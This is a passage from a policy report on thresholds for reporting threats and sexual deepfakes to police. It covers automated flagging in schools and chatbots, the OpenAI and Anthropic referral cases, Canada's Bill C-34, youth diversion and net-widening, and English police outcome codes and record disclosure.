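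Reports should go to someone who can get data from a platform or quickly reach a detective who can. Safe2Say instead sent the Lancaster tip back to the school. Pennsylvania's new law sends reports to ChildLine and then to the police, whereas the version the House passed in May 2026 would have sent them straight to law enforcement. Going through ChildLine takes longer, but it lets child-protection staff see the case too, and they may notice that the boy who made the pictures is in trouble himself.

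Pennsylvania's law doesn't appear to let ChildLine withhold a weak report from the police, and this is the part most worth changing. A reporting duty without a filter repeats the mistake of the early police radio rooms. A hotline could accept every report, have the platform's data preserved at once, and send only the stronger cases to the police, giving a written reason for each one it withheld. The school would meet its duty by reporting, and the police would not automatically open a file on a twelve-year-old with one deleted picture.

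Such a filter can also fail, and staff who fear blame for a missed case will pass everything on, just as teachers do. The staff need protection when they reasonably decide not to pass on a report, as well as a check on their mistakes. Parents already provide part of that check by going to the police themselves, which is how the Lancaster and Issaquah investigations began. The chairman of the Pennsylvania House committee that approved the bill stressed that nothing in it stops them from doing so.

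## Setting the threshold for passing an automatic flag to the police

Reporting laws deal with people who have seen or heard something troubling, but some schools and AI companies also use software that scans messages or camera footage and flags whatever looks dangerous before anyone complains. Staff then have to decide how strong a flag must be before they pass it to the police. People who plan serious violence are so rare that even very accurate software will mostly flag harmless people.

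### Why most flags are false positives

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. The company's detector catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of everyone else.

true flags = 100 × 90% = 90

false flags = 99,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000

More than 99.9 percent of the detector's flags are false positives, even though it correctly ignores 99.9 percent of harmless users. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise it as 99.9 percent accurate. If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would visit about 1,100 harmless people for each planner they found.

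Suppose the company instead has people review the flagged conversations, and they pass on 80 percent of the true flags and 0.1 percent of the false ones. The police now receive 72 true flags and about 100 false ones, so about four referrals in ten concern someone who is planning violence. The company fails to report 28 of the 100 people planning violence, because the detector misses 10 and the reviewers dismiss 18. Real reviewers might struggle to be this accurate. Someone who reads 50 flags a day would see a true one about once a month, among about a thousand from people who were joking, writing fiction or venting.

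The company can tell its reviewers to be stricter or looser. The table adds two more invented settings to the one above.

| Reviewers' rule | True flags kept | False flags kept | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.01% | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 72 | 100 | 28 |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 81 | 1,000 | 19 |

The middle rule finds 27 more planners than the strict rule and adds 90 needless police visits, or about three for each extra planner. The loose rule finds only nine more planners than the middle rule and adds 900 needless visits, or 100 for each. The number of needless visits per extra planner tends to rise as the rule loosens because the stricter rules have already caught the obvious cases. The loose rule therefore makes sense only if missing a planner is at least 100 times as bad as sending police to a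 harmless person.

The loose rule would lead to 100 needless police visits for each extra planner referred. Many people would accept that many visits to stop a mass shooting, but not every planner would carry out an attack. If one in ten would, and the police could stop half of those, a company would have to refer 20 more planners to prevent one attack, which would mean 2,000 needless visits.

The result also depends on how many users are planning violence, which nobody knows. With 10 planners instead of 100, the same detector and reviewers, performing just as well, would refer about seven planners and the same 100 harmless people. The share of correct referrals would drop from 42 percent to 7 percent.

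Moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for another. Reducing both takes better information, and the police have some that a chatbot company lacks, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. A detective who checks this information before sending officers could spare many harmless people a visit.

### What happened when schools scanned pupils' accounts

Some of the few public figures on real alerts concern Gaggle, software that scans pupils' school accounts. The Associated Press analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, and found that Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, almost two-thirds of which school officials judged to be nonissues (Fortune, 2025). More than 200 were false alarms about homework. Students in one photography class had to go to the principal's office over suspected nudity.

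That still leaves about 400 alerts that officials did not dismiss, a far better record than the hypothetical detector's. Gaggle's task is easier because it also looks for problems that are common among teenagers, such as signs of self-harm. A district that buys such software to prevent a shooting should expect nearly all of its useful alerts to be about something else. The Lawrence figures also exclude anything Gaggle failed to flag.

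Alerts can have serious consequences even when nobody is arrested. WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025) reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years, or about one for every seven alerts. The children were hospitalised under the Baker Act, Florida's law on involuntary psychiatric examination. Some of them may have been in real danger, but the count doesn't show how many. Critics say that offhand remarks often trigger these interventions. Sam Boyd, a Southern Poverty Law Center lawyer quoted by Sentinel Colorado, said that very many children remember such an examination as traumatic rather than helpful.

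An automatic flag can also lead to an arrest over something a student says was a joke. In October 2025, news reports from Volusia County, Florida, described a thirteen-year-old who used a school computer to ask ChatGPT how to kill a friend in the middle of class. Gaggle flagged the question and alerted the school's police officer. The boy said he was trolling a friend who had annoyed him, and deputies arrested him.

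It was reasonable to find the boy quickly, because nobody could tell from his question alone whether he meant it. But a school can set a low threshold for talking to a pupil and a much higher one for involving the police. When an alert goes directly to an officer, the police are involved before anyone can decide whether the case meets the higher threshold.

Schools have little evidence of whether the software works. Companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, and outsiders usually see such figures only where a district has kept its own. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, notes that the industry claims to have saved thousands of students' lives, but that the Associated Press found no independent research to support this. The institute also describes a harm that alert counts don't measure. Journalism students in Lawrence successfully campaigned to exclude their files from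 Gaggle's scans, arguing that the software would discourage critical reporting on district staff.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a boy with a bag of crisps even though human reviewers had made the right decision about the automatic alert. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that scans footage from more than 7,000 cameras for firearms. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* describes the intended procedure, in which trained staff in the district's safety department check each alert immediately and notify the police if they validate it. If they cancel it, nothing further should happen.

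On the evening of 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School. Particle News, a news aggregator, gives a timeline based on district records. Omnilert flagged a possible gun at 7:04, and safety staff had cancelled the alert by 7:06. The principal reported it anyway at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23. Stevens, a reporter for the AFRO newspaper, reports that the principal told the school resource officer, who called the county police. Officers ordered Allen to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him before they found that he had been holding Doritos. He later said he had feared for his life.

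The district and an Omnilert spokesperson said the system had operated as designed, and blamed poor lighting. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the boy's hand movement, not the bag, had set off the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general found no bias in the software and recommended more training. The district promised to retrain staff every year and clarified what principals and school officers should do after hours.

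The filter failed because a flag could reach the police without passing through it. In the invented example, reviewers dismiss about 99,900 false flags. If other staff forwarded 1 percent of those, the police would get about 1,000 extra needless calls, ten times as many as the reviewers let through. Having an officer in the building makes such forwarding more likely, because worried staff have someone to tell.

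Training may help, but two changes to the procedure would probably help more. A cancellation should be as prominent as the alert and go to everyone who received it, and only the safety department should be able to send a software flag to the police. A principal who has seen a gun should still be free to call for help without asking anyone.

### OpenAI's threshold before and after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. The company's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and refer it to the police. They found a violation of OpenAI's rules but no "credible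 and imminent planning", which OpenAI at the time required for a referral.

The decision was evidently close. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote that the system had flagged her conversations several times. Employees debated whether to go to the police, and the company's leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold.

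The failure in this case came after detection, as with the 18 planners whom reviewers dismiss in the example, so a looser threshold could have led to a referral. A looser threshold may not have helped with the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. According to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company learned of the attack, then identified an account believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to the police. If no reviewer saw that account before the attack, the threshold for referral made no difference.

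O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers may now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, gives the current standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This keeps the words "imminent" and "credible" from the earlier version but replaces "planning" with "risk". To judge risk, reviewers have to predict what a person will do as well as look for planning in a transcript.

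According to the April post, automated tools flag content, and a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates a small number of escalated cases further, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk, and notifies the police if it finds the risk imminent and credible. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between OpenAI and the user, which this report defines as informal handling.

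According to O'Leary, OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police if it found it today. That is hard to assess, because the company made this judgement knowing what the user went on to do. For a fairer test, OpenAI could mix her file with those of other accounts it banned for violence in the same months, give them all to reviewers who don't know the outcomes, and count how many of the others they refer along with hers. Few people would object if the new criteria led reviewers to refer her account and a dozen others, but referring ten thousand others would be much harder to defend.

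Her case also exposed a weakness of bans. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account she had used and shared it with them. A ban may stop someone from using the product to plan an attack, but the company can then no longer see what that person is doing unless it spots the new account. If it bans a frightening user without making a referral, there may be nobody left to notice if the danger grows.

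On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. Without an earlier figure, we cannot tell whether referrals rose after the criteria changed. We also cannot use the invented example to infer how many of the real referrals were right, even though its total of 172 is similar.

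OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives more exact figures for the company's other dealings with authorities. It lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline and 28 emergency requests from governments for data in the first half of 2026. The company's policy on such requests, OpenAI (2026), lets it disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in three months and received 28 emergency requests in six, which suggests that it now contacts the police about possible violence much more often than they contact it about emergencies.

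OpenAI said its law enforcement referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, traced one of the links to the case of a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to kill his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

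If the lawyer is right, OpenAI should change that practice. Investigators need the chatbot's replies because they might show that a user was writing a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. This warning also passed through two governments, which shows why a local contact matters. O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.

The other link concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him. The entry concludes that the report "plausibly prevented harm". That is reasonable, given that he wrote detailed plans against a named person, but cases a company picks to illustrate its success don't show how its other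 cases turned out.

### An arrest after Anthropic's referral

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case in Lee County, Florida. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring detected the statements, and a human review team reported them. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or terrorism. According to the sheriff, the woman later told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

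Anyone reading those two messages together would be worried, and the sheriff's office could hardly ignore a threat against itself. But the case differs from an ordinary threat because the woman was writing to software, and the sheriff's office would not have seen her words if Anthropic had not passed them on. The referral therefore showed the people she mentioned something she says she wrote as a diary entry, as well as reporting a known offence to the police.

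Where typing a threat is itself an offence, arrests are a poor measure of whether referrals are accurate, because police can arrest people who would never have hurt anyone. A company could refer only people who were venting, see most of them arrested, and wrongly conclude that its threshold was well set.

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, allows it to share personal data with law enforcement if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This is wider than OpenAI's standard because it covers property and doesn't mention imminence. Anthropic's clause sets out what the company may disclose but not what would lead it to make a referral, whereas OpenAI's post describes when it will call the police.

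Anthropic is more specific about milder measures. If it suspects that someone has broken its usage policy, it may warn them, limit their use, or suspend or close their account. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives some idea of how often it gets bans wrong. In the first half of 2025, it received about 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 of the bans, or 3 percent. Many people who are wrongly banned probably never appeal, so the true error rate could be higher. People can appeal a ban, but someone whom Anthropic wrongly refers to the police has no similar remedy, and officers may visit their home before they learn of the referral.

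### Whether the law should require companies to report threats

After Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called for a national threshold at which companies must report credible threats of violence. The main argument for one is that private companies now make this decision alone. OpenAI set the threshold that the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet, later changed it, and could change it back without asking anyone. A public rule would go through a legislature or a regulator, and families could know what it was before a tragedy.

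A common rule would also stop thresholds from varying between companies. Someone banned from one chatbot can open an account with another, and a company known for calling the police may lose customers to one that isn't. If every company had to report the same things, none would gain by not reporting them.

Supporters can point to therapists, who face a similar duty in many American states. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. But a reviewer at an AI company has a transcript and has never met the user, whereas a therapist knows the patient and can often see them again or try other treatment before calling anyone.

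Research on the therapists' duty also provides some of the only evidence on whether fear of a report stops people from seeking help. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced these duties at different times and concluded in 2014 that mandatory versions raised homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided treatment, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of a different profession, and other changes in those states could have affected the result. It is still relevant to chatbot companies, because a person who uses a chatbot as a diary may be one of the few violent people who would accept help if they did not fear a report.

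OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm people down and direct them to crisis services, which works only if they keep talking to it. Users who know that a dark remark might lead police to visit their home may switch to an unmonitored chatbot. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

Reviewing flagged conversations intrudes on users' privacy before anyone calls the police. The Logic reported that bringing chatbots into Canada's online safety law would mean managing "much more intimate and private content" than social media posts. In the invented example, strangers read the private conversations of about 100,000 harmless users to pick out 72 planners. Only about 100 of those harmless users are referred to the police, so most of the intrusion happens inside the company. A stricter referral threshold would not reduce that part.

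Police visits carry risks. Officers who receive a referral will approach the person as someone who may be about to kill, as they did with Taki Allen. The danger may be greatest for users in a mental health crisis, whom a detector is also likely to flag. The Lee County arrest went smoothly, but there is no published rate of injuries after such referrals.

If the law punished companies only for missed attackers, they would probably also report defensively, as mandated reporters and Amazon did, and move towards the loose rule in the table. They might also search less for threats, because a company that must report the threats it knows about has less work and less legal risk if it finds few, unless the law also requires it to search. That requirement would lead companies to read more private conversations.

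In June 2025, OpenAI judged that the account in the Tumbler Ridge case did not show credible and imminent planning, so a duty to report only such planning would not have required a referral. A duty loose enough to cover that account would also cover every user who seemed equally worrying, and the public does not know how many there are. Until someone counts them, the case for a law requiring companies to report every user above a low bar is weak.

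The case for regulating how companies decide is stronger. A law could require each company to publish its threshold, have a trained person review every referral, and record its reasons when staff disagree about whether to call the police. An inspector could then examine a sample of the cases the company decided not to refer. This would have required OpenAI to write down why it did not report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police. A company could still decide against calling the police without automatically being blamed if it turned out to be wrong.

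### Canada's bill

Canada's government has so far chosen guidelines over a reporting duty. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026, would create a Digital Safety Commission and place new duties on social media and chatbot services. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says the Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, the national police, about content suggesting that a person will cause death or serious harm to someone else.

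Most of the chatbot duties in *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) concern what a chatbot does to its users. Operators would have to reduce the risk that it communicates harmful content or behaves in harmful ways. The duty closest to the problem in Tumbler Ridge, where the warning signs were in what the user wrote, is to have measures to intervene in crises. *New act will prevent children under the age of 16 from having accounts on social media services* says chatbot services would also have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds when a user intends to harm themselves or another person.

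B.C. Attorney General Niki Sharma welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that the bill lacks the requirement she had sought for AI companies to report violent content to police. In a Government of British Columbia statement (2026), Sharma said that the province would keep pressing for a national threshold and that she was worried about how long the bill would take to implement.

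That worry is reasonable, because the bill leaves much of the detail for later. The government could specify crisis measures by regulation, and the Commission can't write its guidelines until it exists. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticised the decision to leave dozens of important issues to future regulations. Geist was mainly concerned with the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, but the same problem affects police referrals, because Members of Parliament are debating the bill without knowing what threshold the Commission would recommend.

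The bill is not yet law. After several days of debate in October, it went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, defended it there at the beginning of December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). It was still before the committee on 5 December, when MediaPolicy.ca published *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The committee could still propose a firm reporting duty, so a company that operates in Canada should plan for either version.

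The Commission could revise guidelines as evidence came in, and guidelines would put less pressure on companies to report defensively than a duty with penalties would. But a company could ignore them unless the Commission could check compliance. The bill's requirement for published safety plans may not make that possible, because a plan can describe a careful procedure without showing how often staff follow it.

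### The outcomes that companies and police would have to count

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its threshold is too high or too low. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then another every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI will decide which data is relevant. Rijo notes that the company hasn't promised to include referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

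A useful report would give the number of cases flagged automatically, reviewed by staff, escalated, and referred to the police. Those numbers would show where most cases drop out and how many private conversations staff read. Outsiders could also see how much a change in the criteria had raised referrals.

The company can't supply the most important figures by itself, because only the police know what happened after a referral. Within, say, 90 days, police could send the company a short reply recording whether they did nothing, knocked on a door, took someone to hospital, made an arrest or hurt somebody, and whether they found a weapon or any preparation for an attack. Evidence of preparation would be more informative than an arrest, since the words alone can be enough for a charge. Counting only cases with such evidence would still miss some people who meant what they wrote but hadn't yet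 acted.

Missed cases need a different check. After a serious attack, investigators could ask the main chatbot companies whether the attacker had an account, whether software had flagged it and whether a person had reviewed it. OpenAI has volunteered some of this information, but only after attacks that made international news, at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State. Serious attacks are rare enough that one company might need many years to learn much from its own missed cases, so a regulator would have to pool all the companies' answers.

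## Offering a response short of prosecution

Once police or prosecutors have a case, they have to decide how far to take it. They can do nothing official and leave the matter to the school and the parents, give a warning, offer diversion on conditions such as a course or community service, or prosecute. Warnings and diversion carry a risk of net-widening, because officials can use them on cases they would otherwise have dropped.

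### How charges can halve while the system grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 100 sexual deepfake incidents a year, each caused by a different pupil. Prosecutors charge 20 of the pupils, and schools handle the other 80 informally. The county then opens a diversion programme and has another 100 incidents of the same kind the next year.

| | Before | After the programme opens | After some pupils break their conditions |
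|---|---|---|---|
| Charged | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Diverted and not charged | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Handled informally | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Total under official control | 20 | 50 | 50 |

At first the county can truthfully announce that it charges half as many pupils, ten instead of 20. But it also diverts 40, so the number under official control has risen from 20 to 50. If the incidents are otherwise alike, only ten of the 40 diverted pupils would have gone to court without diversion, and the other 30 would have had a talk or a suspension.

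Then a quarter of the diverted pupils miss sessions or break some other condition, and the prosecutor charges those ten with the original offence, which brings the number of charges back to 20. If both groups break their conditions at the same rate, seven or eight of the ten are pupils whose schools would once have dealt with them, and who are now in court because they broke the conditions of a diversion course.

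The starting split in this example is realistic. *Juvenile Court and Contemporary Diversion* (Mears, Kuch and Greenwald, 2016) cites an estimate that about 80 percent of American police encounters with young people end without an arrest or a referral to court. When the informal group is that large, a programme can widen the net by drawing in a small share of it. In the county above, drawing in one in eight of the pupils whom schools used to handle would offset taking ten pupils out of court.

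### Civil citation and the effort of an arrest

Mears and colleagues explain why police might use a milder option so readily. Their example is civil citation, which Miami-Dade County in Florida introduced in 2007 because its police seemed to be sending too many children to juvenile court for misdemeanours. Florida adopted it statewide in 2011 and in 2015 allowed officers to cite the same child up to three times.

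An officer who catches a child committing a minor offence can issue a citation instead of arresting the child. The child has to admit guilt and report to a coordinator, who chooses a programme that can include up to 50 hours of community service. Some children also have to accept treatment or drug tests. If the child fails to comply, the citation is replaced by an arrest.

Without citations, an officer who wants to do more than warn a child has to take the child in. That is a lot of trouble over something like disrupting a school function, and many officers would give a warning instead. A citation saves them the trip, so they may well cite children they would once have only warned.

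The requirement to admit guilt adds another risk, because a frightened child may admit to something he did not do when an officer offers him a choice between a citation and an arrest. Mears and colleagues also point out that private companies run many diversion programmes and have an interest in more referrals.

They argue that widening is likely but don't measure it. Officers often keep no record of a warning, so researchers can rarely tell which of the children given citations would otherwise have been warned.

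### The evidence on reoffending

Diversion seems to reduce reoffending among young people who would otherwise have gone through the formal process. Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere's (2018) Campbell Collaboration review, *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, covers 19 evaluations, 13 of which assigned young people at random. Some studies tested several kinds of diversion, so the review has 31 comparisons.

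It reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of reoffending are the number who reoffend divided by the number who don't, and a ratio below 1 means that diverted young people have lower odds than those who go through the usual process. If half of the young people who go through the usual process reoffend, their odds are 1. A ratio of 0.77 then gives diverted young people odds of 0.77, which means about 44 percent of them reoffend (0.77 ÷ 1.77).

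| Comparisons pooled | Odds ratio | 95 percent range | Reoffending after diversion, if the usual rate is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.95 | 44% |
| The 24 with random assignment | 0.82 | 0.66 to 1.02 | 45% |
| The 17 randomised ones with the least risk of bias | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.88 | 45% |

The range for all the randomised comparisons just includes 1, which would mean no effect, but some of those studies were flawed. In New York City, for example, officers steered young people they thought low-risk towards diversion. The 17 soundest comparisons show an effect of about the same size, but more clearly. Most of the American studies date from the late 1970s and early 1980s. The review's conclusion applies only to low-risk young people with little or no record.

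*Formal Approaches to Pre-Court Diversion* (Mallion, Hedges and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Youth Endowment Fund, found a similar effect. Across 35 studies, formal diversion programmes were linked to 14 percent less offending, a figure in which the reviewers had moderate confidence. They had low confidence in a 25 percent fall in violence, which was based on five studies. The three British studies showed a small effect that could have been due to chance. The two reviews share some studies, so their findings are only partly independent.

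Lighter programmes may work as well as heavier ones. According to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Informal pre-court diversion*, informal schemes may cut reoffending by 30 percent, although four of the nine studies behind that estimate are low quality. Wilson and colleagues found eight studies that tested both a simple caution and a caution with referral to services, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. This is a good reason not to set a pupil many conditions, since he could break any of them.

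Mears and colleagues, who reviewed earlier research, are more sceptical. They concluded that diversion often makes little or no difference compared with either formal processing or simply counselling a child and letting him go. The randomised results that Wilson and colleagues later pooled are stronger evidence on the comparison with formal processing. They are not evidence on the comparison with letting a child go, because both later reviews compared diversion with the usual formal process.

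### Reducing reoffending while widening the net

The reviews can therefore be right even if diversion does more harm than good in a particular county. In the earlier example of 40 diverted pupils, ten would otherwise have gone to court. If diversion cuts their reoffending from 50 to 44 percent, there are 0.6 fewer reoffenders. Schools would have handled the other 30. If diversion raises their reoffending by just two percentage points, perhaps because they have been officially labelled, there are 0.6 more reoffenders, which cancels the benefit. The county would also pay for 30 extra places, at a cost of about £35,000 a year based on the Youth Endowment Fund's average of £1,170 a child for British informal schemes.

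Nobody knows whether the effect on those 30 is two points up, two points down or nothing. The Youth Justice Board, which oversees youth justice in England and Wales, lists this among the research gaps in its evidence summary, *Targeted Prevention and Diversion* (2026). There is little evidence on when a child would be better off with minimal intervention or none.

*The efficacy of prosecutor-led, adult diversion for misdemeanor offenses* (Nguyen, 2022) measured both effects in a scheme that Philadelphia's prosecutors opened in 2010 for adults charged with non-violent misdemeanours. Participants did 12 to 18 hours of community service and paid their court fees within five to ten weeks. The prosecutor's office then applied to have the case expunged, or wiped from the record. According to a summary by Crime and Justice Policy Lab (2022), Nguyen compared eligible and ineligible defendants before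 and after the scheme began, using 4,179 cases of people aged 18 to 27.

Diversion rose by 22 percentage points. Sentences of jail or probation fell by 8 points and dismissals by 13, so about six in ten of the extra people diverted would otherwise have had their cases dismissed. Yet over five years, reconvictions fell by 8 points, or 35 percent, and total court-imposed supervision time fell by 45 percent. Nguyen calls this a short-term widening followed by a long-term narrowing, and suggests that expungement was a large part of the reason. The share of people whose cases were expunged rose by 18 points, and a clean record makes it easier to find work and housing.

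The scheme had no effect on rearrests, which it should have reduced if clean records led people to commit fewer crimes. Perhaps prosecutors and judges treated rearrested people more leniently if they had no record. Either way, participants benefited, including some whose cases would otherwise have been dismissed, because the scheme removed the arrest record that a dismissal leaves in place.

### Counselling in American laws on sexual images

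Some older sexting laws were written with child offenders in mind, unlike most state laws on AI-made abuse images. Under Pennsylvania's 2012 law on minors who share sexual images, judges had to consider diversion first for the lowest-level offence, which covered a teenager who sent a picture of himself or kept one of another teenager. They could order a class on the consequences of sharing such pictures, and anyone who finished the programme would have the charge expunged. Sharing a picture of a classmate was a more serious offence without the same preference for diversion. The provision is a useful model for a deepfake law, but the preference for diversion would need to extend to sharing pictures of other people.

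A counselling provision also affects whether prosecutors bring charges. A prosecutor whose only available charge is a serious sexual offence may drop the case of a thirteen-year-old boy who made one sexual image of a girl and deleted it. If the law offers counselling after a charge, the same prosecutor may charge him so that he gets it. The counselling may well help him, especially if his school had ignored the girl's complaint, but he now has a case that can end in court if he stops attending.

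The choice of charge can also determine who gets a milder response. Civil citations cover only misdemeanours, so under a rule like Florida's, a boy charged with misdemeanour harassment for making a picture might qualify, while a boy charged with a felony for a similar picture could not.

Legislators could avoid much of this by paying for counselling that doesn't depend on a charge. Turnaround, a programme in England and Wales for children on the edge of the justice system, comes close to this. The Youth Justice Board reports that only 7 percent of the children had a caution or conviction a year after finishing. The evaluation had no comparison group, however, so it cannot show that Turnaround caused the low rate.

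### The codes that English police use

In England and Wales, when a school reports a nude image to the police, they record a crime even if nobody is charged. In *Responding to the taking or sharing of nude and semi-nude images* (2016, updated in 2023), the College of Policing tells officers to record every reported offence of this kind by a young person as a crime. The guidance was written for images that young people take or share, but sexual deepfakes of classmates can also be crimes, because the law normally treats realistic AI images of children as indecent "pseudo-photographs", according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre (2026), a group of specialist lawyers.

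Police then close each crime with a numbered outcome.

| Outcome | What happens to the child | Does the child have to admit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Another agency deals with the matter | No |
| 21 | Police stop because going further is not in the public interest | No |
| 22 | Police take no further action after a course or similar activity | Usually has to accept responsibility |
| 23 | Police put a prosecution on hold and drop it if the child completes an activity | No, but a child who denies the offence cannot have it |
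| 8 | A community resolution, such as an apology | Usually has to accept responsibility |
| 2 | A youth caution, with or without conditions | Yes |
| 1 | A charge | No |

The Youth Justice Board calls Outcomes 8 and 20 to 23 "informal", although all of them leave a police record.

Police use Outcome 21 for many image cases between teenagers, but it is a poor fit for sexual deepfakes. The College of Policing reserves it for cases where the images were not made or shared abusively, and rules it out if there was malicious intent or persistent behaviour. A girl has not consented when a classmate puts her face on a nude body. Some officers might still use Outcome 21 for a boy who showed one picture to one friend, but most deepfakes of classmates will probably need a different outcome code.

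Outcome 23 is the most likely alternative to a caution or charge. It dates from April 2026. The Youth Justice Legal Centre says that every force must now offer deferred prosecution and that no offence is legally excluded. Because Outcome 23 requires no admission, it may help children who say nothing to the police. The Youth Justice Board cites research in which some Black boys missed out on diversion because they distrusted the police and would not admit responsibility. No national evaluation has yet tested whether Outcome 23 helps them.

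Outcome 23 also has a built-in check on net-widening, because police must have enough evidence to prosecute. Outcome 22 lacks that check, and the Youth Justice Legal Centre says that police can use it in some cases where the evidence falls short. Yet *Outcomes for Recorded Crimes* (2026), the Home Office guidance for officers, says that a suspect given Outcome 22 must be told that police will record him as responsible for the crime. Police may therefore send a boy they could not have charged on a course and record him as responsible for a sexual image offence.

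Performance figures may add to the temptation. Police chiefs now count diversion as a "resolved" outcome, and the Home Office wants forces to reduce unresolved outcomes. This removes one reason to prefer a caution to a course, but it also lets a force improve its figures by sending a boy on a course when his case would otherwise have stayed unresolved.

### What the records can later disclose

A police record matters most when the boy applies for a job. The Disclosure and Barring Service runs record checks for employers in England and Wales, and people who want to work with children usually need an "enhanced" check. According to the *Statutory disclosure guidance*, an enhanced certificate can include police information about matters that never led to a caution or conviction, if a chief officer reasonably believes it is relevant.

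*GD8*, the guidance for police disclosure staff, says that disclosure is "unlikely" for a single image case closed with Outcome 21. It also says that nobody can promise the case won't be disclosed, and a later pattern of behaviour can change the decision. A boy who got Outcome 21 at fourteen and was investigated again at nineteen might see both matters on his certificate when he applied to train as a teacher.

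This guidance covers only Outcome 21, so a boy whose deepfake case ended in Outcome 22 or 23 cannot rely on it. The Youth Endowment Fund says any out-of-court outcome may show on an enhanced check. Of these outcomes, a standard check shows only a youth caution with conditions, and only for three months. A conviction can stay on certificates much longer. Some childhood convictions drop off after five and a half years, but Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Criminal Record Disclosure for Children* notes that convictions for specified offences, many of them sexual, never do.

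Diversion is therefore much less serious than a conviction, but much more serious than a talk at school. A head teacher who hears that the police will "only" give a boy an Outcome 22 should know that it could come up in a job interview ten years later. The rules may soon soften, because the government promised in its May 2026 white paper to publish proposals on childhood criminal records by the end of the year.

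### Safeguards

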